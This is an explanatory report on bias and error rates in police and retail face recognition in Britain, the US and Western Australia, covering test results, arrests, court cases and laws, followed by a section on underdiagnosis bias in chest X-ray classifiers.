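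These findings undermine the government's main reassurance, because the rules behind it protect people only if investigators know them. In both written answers, Jones said that a trained user and an investigating officer must look at every possible match, and in the second Jones added that officers must make further enquiries before acting.

The inspectors warned of a risk of wrongful arrest, but neither Bot Mutiny nor CaraComp reports how many cases the inspectors sampled or how many wrongful arrests they found, if any. A reliable count would be difficult because, according to CaraComp, the police do not always log their use of the software. Some people may therefore have become suspects without any record of why.

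Police sometimes search with composite images, the modern form of a police artist's sketch, rather than photographs. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that it had done this. One of the academics who developed the composite system said recognition rates with such images are very poor.

The inspectors said the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that the Idemia algorithm had not yet replaced it when they inspected. In March 2026 Jones said that police would test the new service "in the coming months" and that the results would inform decisions about a wider rollout. The government has committed £26 million to the system.

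### Live cameras in London

Police in Britain scanned 8.6 million faces with live face recognition in 2025, up from 4.7 million in 2024, according to Wilding. POST counts 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales as users in March 2026. Essex Police paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

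The cameras are usually on a marked van. When a passing face scores at or above the threshold against someone on the watchlist, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. An alert alone isn't enough for an arrest. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition*, the officer must have reasonable grounds to think the person committed an offence.

The Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025, resulting in 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, according to its annual report. Ten of the alerts were false, and eight of those flagged a Black person.

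Ten false alerts among 3.1 million faces is a rate of 0.0003%, or one in about 310,000, which measures the risk to a passer-by. Ten among 2,077 alerts is 0.5%, or one in about 200, which matters more to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert. Neither rate is high, but the second is about 1,500 times the first.

Both rates may be too low. An alert counts as false only if someone establishes that the person was not the one on the watchlist, which may never happen if officers let the person walk on. The number of faces can also exceed the number of people, because someone who passes the van twice is counted twice.

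Ten false alerts is a small sample, but the fact that eight involved Black people is probably not due to chance. Even if half of the passers-by had been Black, far above the Black share of London's population, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people only about 5% of the time. The watchlist may explain part of the imbalance if many of the people on it are Black.

### Shaun Thompson's case

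The Metropolitan Police's cameras have wrongly flagged people including Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who campaigns against knife crime. Officers questioned him for more than 20 minutes (30 by his own account) and made him show identification, but did not arrest him.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the force to the High Court. At the hearing in January 2026, their lawyer, Dan Squires, concentrated on police discretion, not error rates. He argued that the force's rules allow cameras in most of London's public spaces, so nobody could cross the city without being scanned. The force's lawyer, Anya Proops, called misidentification "a vanishingly small problem".

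That is a fair description of the risk to an average passer-by, on the force's own figures, but a less convincing answer to Thompson, who had to prove his identity to the police. The judges' decision was still pending on 1 April 2026.

### How the NEC software performed in tests

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use software from the Japanese company NEC. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested this software for NPL with 401 volunteers who later featured in the tests of Cognitec and Idemia. In summer 2022, the volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times during real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff.

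NPL later replayed the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. It counted false alerts with the volunteers left off the list, and measured how often the system recognised the volunteers with them added. The table gives both rates, and the number of people in each ethnic group who set off at least one false alert.

| Threshold | Right person recognised | False alert rate | Asian people | Black people | White people |
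|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks and white volunteers 45%. After adjusting for this difference, the software wrongly flagged Black people about 11 times as often as white people at a threshold of 0.56. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance at 0.60, the default setting, and recommended that forces use at least 0.60 where they can.

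The Metropolitan Police cited the study as evidence that its system was free of bias. Fussey objected that the test had too little data to support that claim. At a threshold of 0.60, only six people had false alerts, or seven when NPL let the software accept less reliable face detections and more angled faces. None of the seven was white. If false alerts were equally likely for everyone, a group of seven would include no white people less than 2% of the time, though a pattern picked out after the results are known always looks stronger than it is. The result at least gives little support to the claim that the groups are equal.

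The test used a far longer watchlist than the police would. For a list of 10,000, Mansfield estimated one false alert in about 6,000 faces at the default setting. At that rate, 3.1 million faces would produce about 520 false alerts, but the Metropolitan Police reported ten. The force probably used a stricter threshold or shorter watchlists, though some false alerts may also have gone uncounted.

Mansfield also estimated false alert rates for a 10,000-person watchlist with the same ethnic mix as the people the Metropolitan Police arrest. At a threshold of 0.56, the rate was about one in 920 for Black women, one in 1,000 for Black men and Asian men, and one in 5,800 for white men. The rate for Asian women was below one in 10,000, presumably because few Asian women would be on such a list.

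On the most crowded day, the system recognised people shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller people on 91%, probably because other pedestrians hid the shorter ones from the camera. Black women had the lowest recognition rate, 83% compared with 90% for everyone else. This difference was not quite statistically significant.

### How the Corsight software performed

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the same videos to test a competing product, this time with a watchlist of 180,000. The table gives the share of walks that set off a false alert. Corsight's scores are on a different scale from NEC's, and some forces have set Corsight's threshold at 55.

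| Group | Threshold 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 5.02% | 2.67% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
| Black men | 1.76% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0.00% |
| Asian women | 0.75% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asian men | 0.67% | 0.44% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| White women | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.23% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Everyone | 1.20% | 0.52% | 0.17% | 0.05% |

At a threshold of 45, the system recognised 94% of the volunteers on the watchlist, and at 55 it recognised 89%. It gave no false alerts above 61. The system did not miss darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people. At 55, the recognition rate was highest for Black men, at 94%, and lowest for white men, at 86%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

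NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences in false alerts were not significant. But only three people had false alerts at that setting, too few to show whether the groups differ, and the entire 0.83% rate for Black women came from one woman who set off the system several times. At a much looser threshold of 40, which produced more errors, the rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, a difference far too large to be chance.

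At a threshold of 50, whether NPL considers the software equitable depends on the length of the watchlist. NPL counts a statistically significant difference as inequitable only if it matters in practice, which it judges by national police guidance that false alerts should be rarer than one in 1,000. With 18,000 people on the list, NPL expects a false alert for about one Black woman in 375, so the software fails. With 1,800 people, the figure is about one in 3,700, so the software passes. A shorter list makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but Black women's rate remains the same multiple of everyone else's.

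The false alert rate also varied by age. At a threshold of 45, it was 3.23% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.30% for those aged 12 to 20. In NIST's search tests, teenagers had higher rates than young adults, so police can't assume that one product's age pattern will hold for another.

### Searches from an officer's phone

Some police officers can now photograph a person in the street and immediately run a face recognition search. Computer Weekly describes trials of a phone app for this in South Wales, Gwent and Cheshire, and the Metropolitan Police also plans to introduce handheld devices.

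When Mansfield tested NEC's software for this use, every search was for someone in the database, and the software ranked the right person first each time. The app uses no threshold, so a search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong matches.

A score threshold of 0.66 would have removed every false match except those involving identical twins, because the highest score for any other wrong person was 0.653. It would also have rejected five correct matches, four because of reflections in the person's glasses and one because the sun had left the eyes in shadow. In such cases, an officer standing in front of the person can take another picture.

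An officer using a phone also chooses whom to scan. Bot Mutiny reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales officers chose for these checks in 2025, but only about 7% of the population. Per resident, they were about four times as likely as white people to be scanned, and so to be exposed to any error. The comparison is rough, because the people officers meet on patrol are not a cross-section of residents.

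### The trial in Western Australia

Western Australia Police ran a five-month live trial in 2026, also with NEC software, according to McConvey's *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (2026). The police reported scanning 1,380,882 faces in 100 deployments at 43 locations. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) reports 292 alerts, nine of them wrong.

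| | Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Western Australia Police, five months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 3.1 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 292 |
| False alerts | 10 | 9 |
| False alerts per face | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 153,000 |
| False alerts per alert | 1 in 208 | 1 in 32 |
| Arrests | 962 | 122 |

Western Australia Police quoted an error rate of 0.00065% for their facial recognition trial, measured as a share of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the rate was 3.1%. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that the campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police calculation.

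The Australian system produced about twice as many false alerts per face scanned as London's, but the share of its alerts that were false was more than six times as high. The second ratio is larger mostly because fewer wanted people walked past the Australian cameras, as in the example of the casino that few cheats visit. London's cameras produced an alert for about one face in 1,500, and Western Australia's for about one in 4,700. At the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, the police scanned 223,749 faces and had 15 alerts.

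The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that all nine false alerts led to some interaction with the person, but that nobody was arrested or complained. The reported figures do not give the nine people's ethnicity, sex or age. That matters in a state where Aboriginal advocates and the privacy watchdog had called the consultation rushed and inadequate (Burt, 2026, *Western Australia Police criticized for cutting corners on LFR consultation, PIA*). Nine cases are too few to establish a small difference between groups, but they could reveal a very large one, as the ten in London do.

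EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) notes that the police have not said how many of the 122 arrests followed from alerts. The figures are consistent with most of the arrests having followed from them. Besides the arrests, the police credited the alerts with encounters with 146 registered sex offenders and with finding 10 people for welfare checks, for a total of 278 outcomes, close to the 283 correct alerts.

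### The forces' case for the technology

Police forces argue that face recognition finds wanted people they would otherwise miss or take much longer to find. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* cites the 962 arrests in London, over a quarter of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. It also credits retrospective searches with 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. The Home Office's *Police use of Facial Recognition* (2023) cites a South Wales study in which searches identified people within minutes, compared with about 14 days before.

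Speed is the strongest part of this case, because officers could hardly search millions of photographs by eye. The arrest totals are harder to interpret, because officers would have caught some of those people anyway and nobody has published a comparison with similar areas where the police did not use the cameras. Wilding's analysis of arrests suggests that theft is the most common offence, although police publicity tends to feature violent crimes.

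The police have also claimed savings. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on face recognition for the NPCC, told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods costs 53.9% more in officer hours. The Metropolitan Police confirmed to Wilding that this calculation did not account for the price of the technology or the offences involved. Wilding asked six other forces, the Home Office and the NPCC whether they had assessed cost-effectiveness, and none had.

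There is even less evidence that face recognition deters crime. Blanch told the Perth radio station 6PR that arrests were only part of the Australian trial's success and that people were safer (*Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial*, 2026). In Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police reported a 12% fall in some crimes in a ward with fixed cameras. But Wilding found that crime had risen in one of the areas immediately around the cameras and in three of the six neighbouring wards, so some offenders may have moved elsewhere.

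## Legal limits on police and shops, and what they have changed

The strictest laws on face recognition prevent false matches by barring the police from running searches at all. San Francisco passed such a ban in May 2019. By then, about half of Americans were in a face database that the police could search, according to a Georgetown University study cited by Fortune (2019). The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counts 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically on the technology, though some of these laws regulate it without banning it.

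Police can get around a city ban by asking a neighbouring force to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that San Francisco police did this at least five times, through a regional intelligence centre and the police in nearby Daly City. None of the five produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, made at least 13 such requests from 2020, according to FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help*. In Massachusetts, the police chief of Northampton told reporters that officers could use results from other agencies and from businesses. An ACLU lawyer pointed out in The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) that the city's ban contains no such exception.

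A ban with a loophole can still prevent most searches. San Francisco police made five known requests in about five years, whereas Detroit, a smaller city, ran 115 searches in 2020 alone. San Francisco's total may be higher, since its former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, said that police were using the technology without admitting it. It is harder to tell whether bans prevent wrongful arrests. None of the known cases involves the San Francisco or Austin police, but the same is true of nearly every American city.

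Public opposition can have a similar effect without a ban. In early 2026, the Milwaukee police and the county sheriff both stopped using or exploring face recognition (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). In Congress, lawmakers have revived a bill that would require federal agencies to have explicit authorisation for biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

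### Europe's limits on live cameras

The European Union's AI Act forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, but with exceptions. Where it is strictly necessary, police may use it to:

- look for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

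A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and a judge or an independent authority must then approve each one. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

Ordinary theft is not on the list of crimes, so the Act would rule out much of what London's cameras do. Fewer scans should mean fewer false alerts, but this is inferred from the rules, not measured. The ban sets no maximum error rate for the scans it allows.

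Searches of stored images face weaker rules, which take effect later. The Act classes the systems used for these searches as high-risk. Suppliers will have to examine their training data for bias, and police will not be allowed to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. Two trained people will have to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless national law exempts police from this check where it is deemed disproportionate.

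These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will now apply to biometric systems and the others in the same annex from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Retrospective searches, the kind behind the known American arrests, will therefore go without these safeguards until then.

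### What Detroit agreed to

In June 2024, Robert Williams settled with the city of Detroit, whose police had arrested him after a false match and a line-up. The city paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The terms are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

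Under the central rule, Detroit police can't arrest anyone or ask for a warrant based on a match alone, or on a match plus a line-up. They also need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records. Two senior officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing.

Other rules are meant to keep the match from contaminating the line-up. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that showing a witness a lookalike found by a computer creates "a rigged lineup". A supervisor must now confirm that independent evidence points to the suspect before officers hold a photo line-up. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the contractor who picked Williams. The officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's, must show them one at a time, and must not mention face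 recognition.

The line-up also can't include the photograph that the search returned. This is sensible, because the search returned that photograph for its resemblance to the probe, and another photograph of the same person may look less like the culprit.

Before a name reaches a detective, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree with the match. The report they send must list anything that makes the probe image unreliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face, and it must accompany any request for a warrant. It also includes a warning that the result "will always be false" if the culprit has no photograph in the database. Examiners record how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database, but the form doesn't require them to record how those photographs ranked in the search. The method proposed by Bhatta and colleagues needs both to spot a chance lookalike.

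New detectives must take training on how a face recognition search works, what makes a submitted photo unreliable, and the evidence that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin. All sworn officers receive annual training on the rules.

Finally, the department had to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a match, and tell the prosecutor about any that lacked independent evidence. The police have told BridgeDetroit that the review is complete, but did not immediately supply its findings. The findings could be better evidence than any list of known wrongful arrests, because the review covered every such case in the department's log, including those that never reached a lawyer or a reporter.

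### Whether the settlement worked

Detroit police ran nine face recognition searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024. BridgeDetroit reports a 91% fall since 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year.

The department attributes the fall to stricter policies it introduced in August 2024, but the decline must have begun earlier. Even if all 28 searches in 2024 took place before August, that pace would have produced 48 over a full year, about half the 2023 figure. The earlier decline may be due to tighter rules the police chief announced in August 2023, after the arrest of Porcha Woodruff.

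Fewer searches don't necessarily mean that each search is safer. The department says it has no figures on how many arrests follow from face recognition. The ACLU knows of no wrongful arrest in Detroit after Woodruff's, but that is weak evidence that the new procedures work. If the department ran about 100 searches a year from 2017 to 2023, its three known wrongful arrests work out to roughly one per 200 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would produce about 0.2 wrongful arrests, so the most likely number would be zero even if the new procedures had no effect.

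Examiners now seem to reject more candidates, which is a better sign. In 2020, 60% of search requests produced a possible match. In 2025, only one of the nine requests produced a lead, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). If the old rate still applied, a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time. However, the department may define a lead more narrowly than it defined a possible match, and the probe images may have been worse.

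The rules have not changed who the police search for. In 2020, all but four of the people in the probe images were Black, and all nine searches in 2025 were for Black men.

The settlement doesn't bind other police forces in Michigan. They can ask the state police to run a search, or apply for access to the software and search police photographs themselves. Detroit's police department can't propose weakening the new protections until the middle of 2028.

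### State laws on arrests

Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, counts 15 states that limit police use of face recognition, two more than the Security Industry Association's later guide. The table gives the main rules as of January 2025; Indiana's law on line-ups is newer.

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| A match can't be the sole basis for an arrest | Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia, Washington |
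| Defendants must learn that police used face recognition | Colorado, Maryland, Montana, New Jersey, Washington |
| Police may search only for serious crimes | Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Utah, Vermont |
| Police need a warrant, a court order or probable cause to search | Maine, Massachusetts, Montana, Utah |
| The software must meet testing or accuracy standards | Colorado, Virginia |

The most common rule, that a match cannot be the sole basis for an arrest, is also one of the weakest. Laperruque points out that a match can still be the overwhelming reason for the arrest if police add other evidence. It may be enough for a witness to pick out of a line-up the lookalike that the software found.

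Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, goes a little further. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182*, a match can help to establish probable cause only with "additional, independently obtained evidence". The bill doesn't specify whether a line-up held because of the match counts as independent evidence, whereas under Detroit's rules such a line-up isn't enough. David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland blames Kimberlee Williams's arrest on the state's unwillingness to specify what investigation must follow a match. She was arrested in 2021, before the law took effect, so her case is an example of what can happen without such a law and can't be used to judge whether this one works.

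Warnings alone have often failed to prevent wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter to the Maryland State Police that in most of the known cases, police had received a warning that a match was only a lead.

Laperruque would base the rules on a warrant requirement. This should stop police from identifying protesters or worshippers, and it would rarely delay a genuine investigation, because a picture of somebody committing a crime already gives a judge reason to approve the search. It would do little to prevent false matches, because a judge can approve a search for the thief in a picture without knowing that the software will return somebody else. Limiting searches to serious crimes reduces the number of searches, and so the number of chances for a false match. Detroit's present rules exclude shop thefts, such as the one in Williams's case.

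### Telling the defendant

The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from police in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used face recognition software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court set a minimum for what prosecutors must disclose about face recognition searches in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a fatal shooting had run a photograph through face recognition software, using an image from an Instagram profile that an informant had given them. Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial. The court unanimously ordered them to disclose which tools the police had used and how. It did not yet require them to disclose the software's source code, because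 Miles had not shown a need for it.

The prosecution had already handed over two lists of ten candidates. Pictures of Miles took the top five places on one, but he came only eighth on the other. No witness had identified him as the gunman. A defence lawyer can use a candidate list to ask whether the police looked at anyone else. For most defendants, such a list is probably more useful than source code, which can't show how an officer treated the result.

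Courts elsewhere have been less willing to require disclosure. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) describes the case of Willie Lynch, whom Florida police identified as a drug dealer from a match that the software rated one star for confidence. Lynch did not learn of this at trial. An appeal court refused to intervene because he had not shown that the information would probably have changed the verdict.

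Disclosure comes too late to prevent an arrest, but it can end the harm sooner. Nijeer Parks, wrongly arrested in New Jersey in 2019, considered a plea deal although he was innocent. A defendant like him needs to know early that the case began with a face recognition match that could be wrong. Disclosure would also make wrongful arrests easier to count, so the recorded number might rise at first even if the true number did not.

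### Testing and records in Britain

The Equality Act 2010 requires British public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

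The National Physical Laboratory then tested that software on the street in 2022, and Mansfield used the results to recommend a threshold of at least 0.60. Testing can therefore lead to settings with fewer false alerts. But the duty requires police only to consider equality. Police chiefs already knew the national database software was biased when they restored its lower threshold in October 2024.

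Data protection law also allows the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to check police forces. In August 2026 it published audits of five forces in England and Wales, which accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists the areas that needed improvement, including training, record keeping, the source and retention of images, and checks for accuracy and bias. Some recommendations concern breaches of the rules and others are advice on good practice, so the total is a poor measure of how badly the forces were doing. The police inspectorate's report of 11 November 2026 described some of the same weaknesses.

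Britain had no statute specifically on police face recognition when POST reviewed the rules in 2026. Forces rely on common law, general legislation, codes of practice and their own policies. The government wants to replace these with a single legal framework, and its consultation closed in February 2026. One question for any new law is which databases the police may search. POST notes that forces have run face searches on the passport database, which holds pictures of more than 45 million people, most of whom the police have never had a reason to photograph.

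### Rite Aid and false alerts in shops

A shop can act on a false match without a warrant, line-up or prosecutor. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federation of American Scientists reports that staff confronted customers because of false matches, expelled some of them, and searched an 11-year-old girl.

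In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against Rite Aid over its use of face recognition. It found that the company had started using the system without proper safeguards, and that false positives were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately few white residents. The effects of higher error rates and heavier use multiply. If a system errs twice as often in one kind of neighbourhood, and the company scans three times as many people there, that neighbourhood will have six times as many false alerts.

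The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The company had stopped using it about three years earlier and has since closed its shops, so the ban can have prevented few, if any, false alerts. It is mainly useful as a warning to other retailers that deploying the technology without testing it or training staff can break the law. This one case doesn't show how many retailers have changed their practices.

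Private lawsuits are another remedy. Illinois lets people sue companies that misuse biometric data, and Lesley recommends similar laws elsewhere. A face recognition match by a shop can also lead to an arrest. The ACLU of Maryland listed six lawsuits over wrongful arrests, including one against EssilorLuxottica, an eyewear company.

### Regulation or prohibition

People who want to regulate police face recognition rather than ban it argue that a ban gives up real benefits to prevent mistakes that could be avoided without one. When San Francisco passed its ban, the think tank ITIF said that good oversight could ensure proper use. The Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation’s Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement* (2024) supported Maryland's law as a compromise that let police keep a useful tool. Michigan's state police say that without the software, examiners would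 have to compare images by hand, which would be slow and costly.

The Federation of American Scientists argues for stricter regulation. It credits face recognition with helping police in New Delhi identify almost 3,000 missing children, but doubts that anyone can completely remove the software's bias in the near term. It also argues that a human check is not enough. It wants detailed rules on when police may search and what they may do with the result, and no use of the software where the likely harm exceeds the benefit.

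Opponents answer that police ignore procedures. The American arrests support this claim, as do the skipped reviews in New York and the British investigators who didn't know that a match was only a lead. Detroit is the best counterexample, with no recorded breach of its policy in 2025. But a court can enforce Detroit's rules, officers who break them can lose their jobs, and the police commissioners receive a weekly report on every search. Few other forces have similar oversight.

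Under rules strict enough to satisfy many critics, Detroit police obtained one lead from face recognition in a year, so a complete ban would have made little practical difference. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the fall in searches but told BridgeDetroit that the number should be zero. A supporter of the technology could reply that one lead in a murder case may be worth having if the safeguards work.

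Lesley argues that more accurate software would leave the underlying problems in place, partly because the algorithms learn from decades of biased policing data. That is doubtful for training, since developers mostly use pictures from the internet, often of celebrities. The argument is much stronger when applied to the photo databases police search and their choice of whom to search for. In one year, New Orleans police asked to use face recognition to identify 15 people, 14 of whom were Black. Even if error rates were equal, Black residents would still face nearly all the risk of a false match.

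Police use of face recognition would be open to objection even if the system made no errors, because a search of driving licence photographs puts millions of people into a line-up for a crime that nobody suspects them of. Lesley adds that people who think they are being watched are less likely to join a protest. However, POST cites Home Office research in which 64% of the public supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it. A majority could still support the practice if it were unfair to the people who are searched for most often.

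Limiting which photographs police can search partly answers this objection. Detroit's examiners first search a database that includes police mugshots, and need a supervisor's approval to request a search of the state's wider collection. This keeps most drivers out of the first search, but it concentrates the remaining risk on people with a police photograph, including those who, like Alvi Choudhury in England, have one only because officers once arrested them by mistake.

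## Missed diagnoses in X-rays and other medical scans

In a large test, software that reads chest X-rays labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, under 20 or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*). Much of the later research builds on this result or disputes it. The software applies one threshold to everyone, as a face search does, and researchers disagree about whether the gap comes from the software, the threshold or the medical records used to test it.

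### How a classifier misses a disease

Several of the main studies classify X-rays with DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers. It reduces each X-ray to 1,024 numbers, and a final layer weights and adds up these to give a score between 0 and 1 for each of about 14 labels. Most labels are conditions such as pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). One label, "no finding", means the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases.

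If the classifier wrongly labels a scan "no finding", the error counts as a false positive because the score for that label reached the threshold. For the patient it is a false negative, because a disease goes unreported. The underdiagnosis rate is therefore the false positive rate of the "no finding" label. Overdiagnosis is the opposite error, in which a healthy patient does not get the label.

Suppose a hospital runs a classifier on 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and disease is twice as common in group A.

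| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 400 | 200 |
| Sick patients labelled "no finding" | 40 | 40 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 20% |
| Healthy patients | 600 | 800 |
| Healthy patients flagged as ill | 120 | 80 |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 20% | 10% |
| All "no finding" results | 520 | 760 |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 7.7% | 5.3% |

The classifier misses 40 sick people in each group, but a sick person in group B is twice as likely to be missed. A doctor who looks only at the "no finding" results would get the opposite impression, because a smaller share of them are wrong in group B, where more people are healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same reversal in real data, where women and younger patients had higher underdiagnosis rates but their "no finding" results tended to be more reliable.

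They still treat the underdiagnosis rate as the main concern, particularly if a hospital uses the software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, because a patient wrongly labelled healthy then goes to the back of the queue.

### The 2021 study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on each of three public X-ray collections and on all three combined. The table shows which groups had the highest underdiagnosis rates.

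| Collection | Hospital | Images | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford, California | 223,648 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH), Maryland | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | – | 707,626 | Women | 0–20 |

The researchers gave the network only the images, not the patients' details. They split each collection at random into training, tuning and testing sets, keeping all of a patient's images in the same set. They used the same threshold for every group, choosing the one with the best F1 score. This score combines the share of "no finding" results that are correct with the share of disease-free X-rays that are labelled "no finding".

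Only the Boston collection included patients' race and insurance, and only for those admitted to intensive care. About 68% of its images were of white patients, 19% of Black patients and 6% of Hispanic patients. Black and Hispanic patients had higher underdiagnosis rates than white patients, and patients on Medicaid had higher rates than those with other insurance. The researchers left out Medicare, the programme mainly for people over 65, because its patients differ so much in age from the rest.

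Patients who belonged to two of the affected groups often fared even worse. Hispanic women had a higher rate of missed diagnoses than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. *CheXclusion* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a similar pattern for individual diseases. It reports that women fared worst in every collection, and that Hispanic and Medicaid patients fared worst in the Boston one.

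The NIH collection is the exception, with higher rates of missed diagnoses for men and the very old. It included few people over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its scientists are studying, so the results are a poor guide to ordinary hospitals.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, like group B in the example, so the software leaned towards classifying them as healthy. If it were simply worse at reading their X-rays, both kinds of error should be more common in those groups.

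The 2021 paper shows each group's rates mainly in charts. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives exact figures for the same type of network on Boston X-rays. The underdiagnosis rate was 25% for Black patients, 19% for white patients and 17% for Asian patients. By sex, it was 21% for women and 19% for men. The researchers set the threshold to give an overall rate of 20%, so only the differences between groups are informative. For every 100 X-rays showing disease, the network missed about six more among Black patients than among white patients.

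### Whether the records created the gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, argued that these tests could not show whether the software itself was biased, partly because disease is less common in some groups. In the Stanford data, 7% to 9% of X-rays of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race. For women under 40, the figures were 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. A network trained on such data can learn that young patients' X-rays are more often normal. It will then tend to give them higher "no finding" scores, so more of the young patients who are sick will cross the threshold used for all patients and be missed.

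The labels in these collections are also unreliable. A program extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody re-examined the hundreds of thousands of X-rays. In Stanford's own comparison of the program with radiologists, the program's F1 score for "no finding" was only 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

Errors like these can make a fair classifier look unfair. Suppose a classifier actually misses 10% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups from the example, and the labelling program marks 5% of healthy people as ill. The classifier will correctly call most of those mislabelled people healthy, but each one will appear in the test results as a missed diagnosis. Group B has more healthy people to mislabel and fewer sick ones, so its apparent underdiagnosis rate rises to 23%, compared with 16% for group A.

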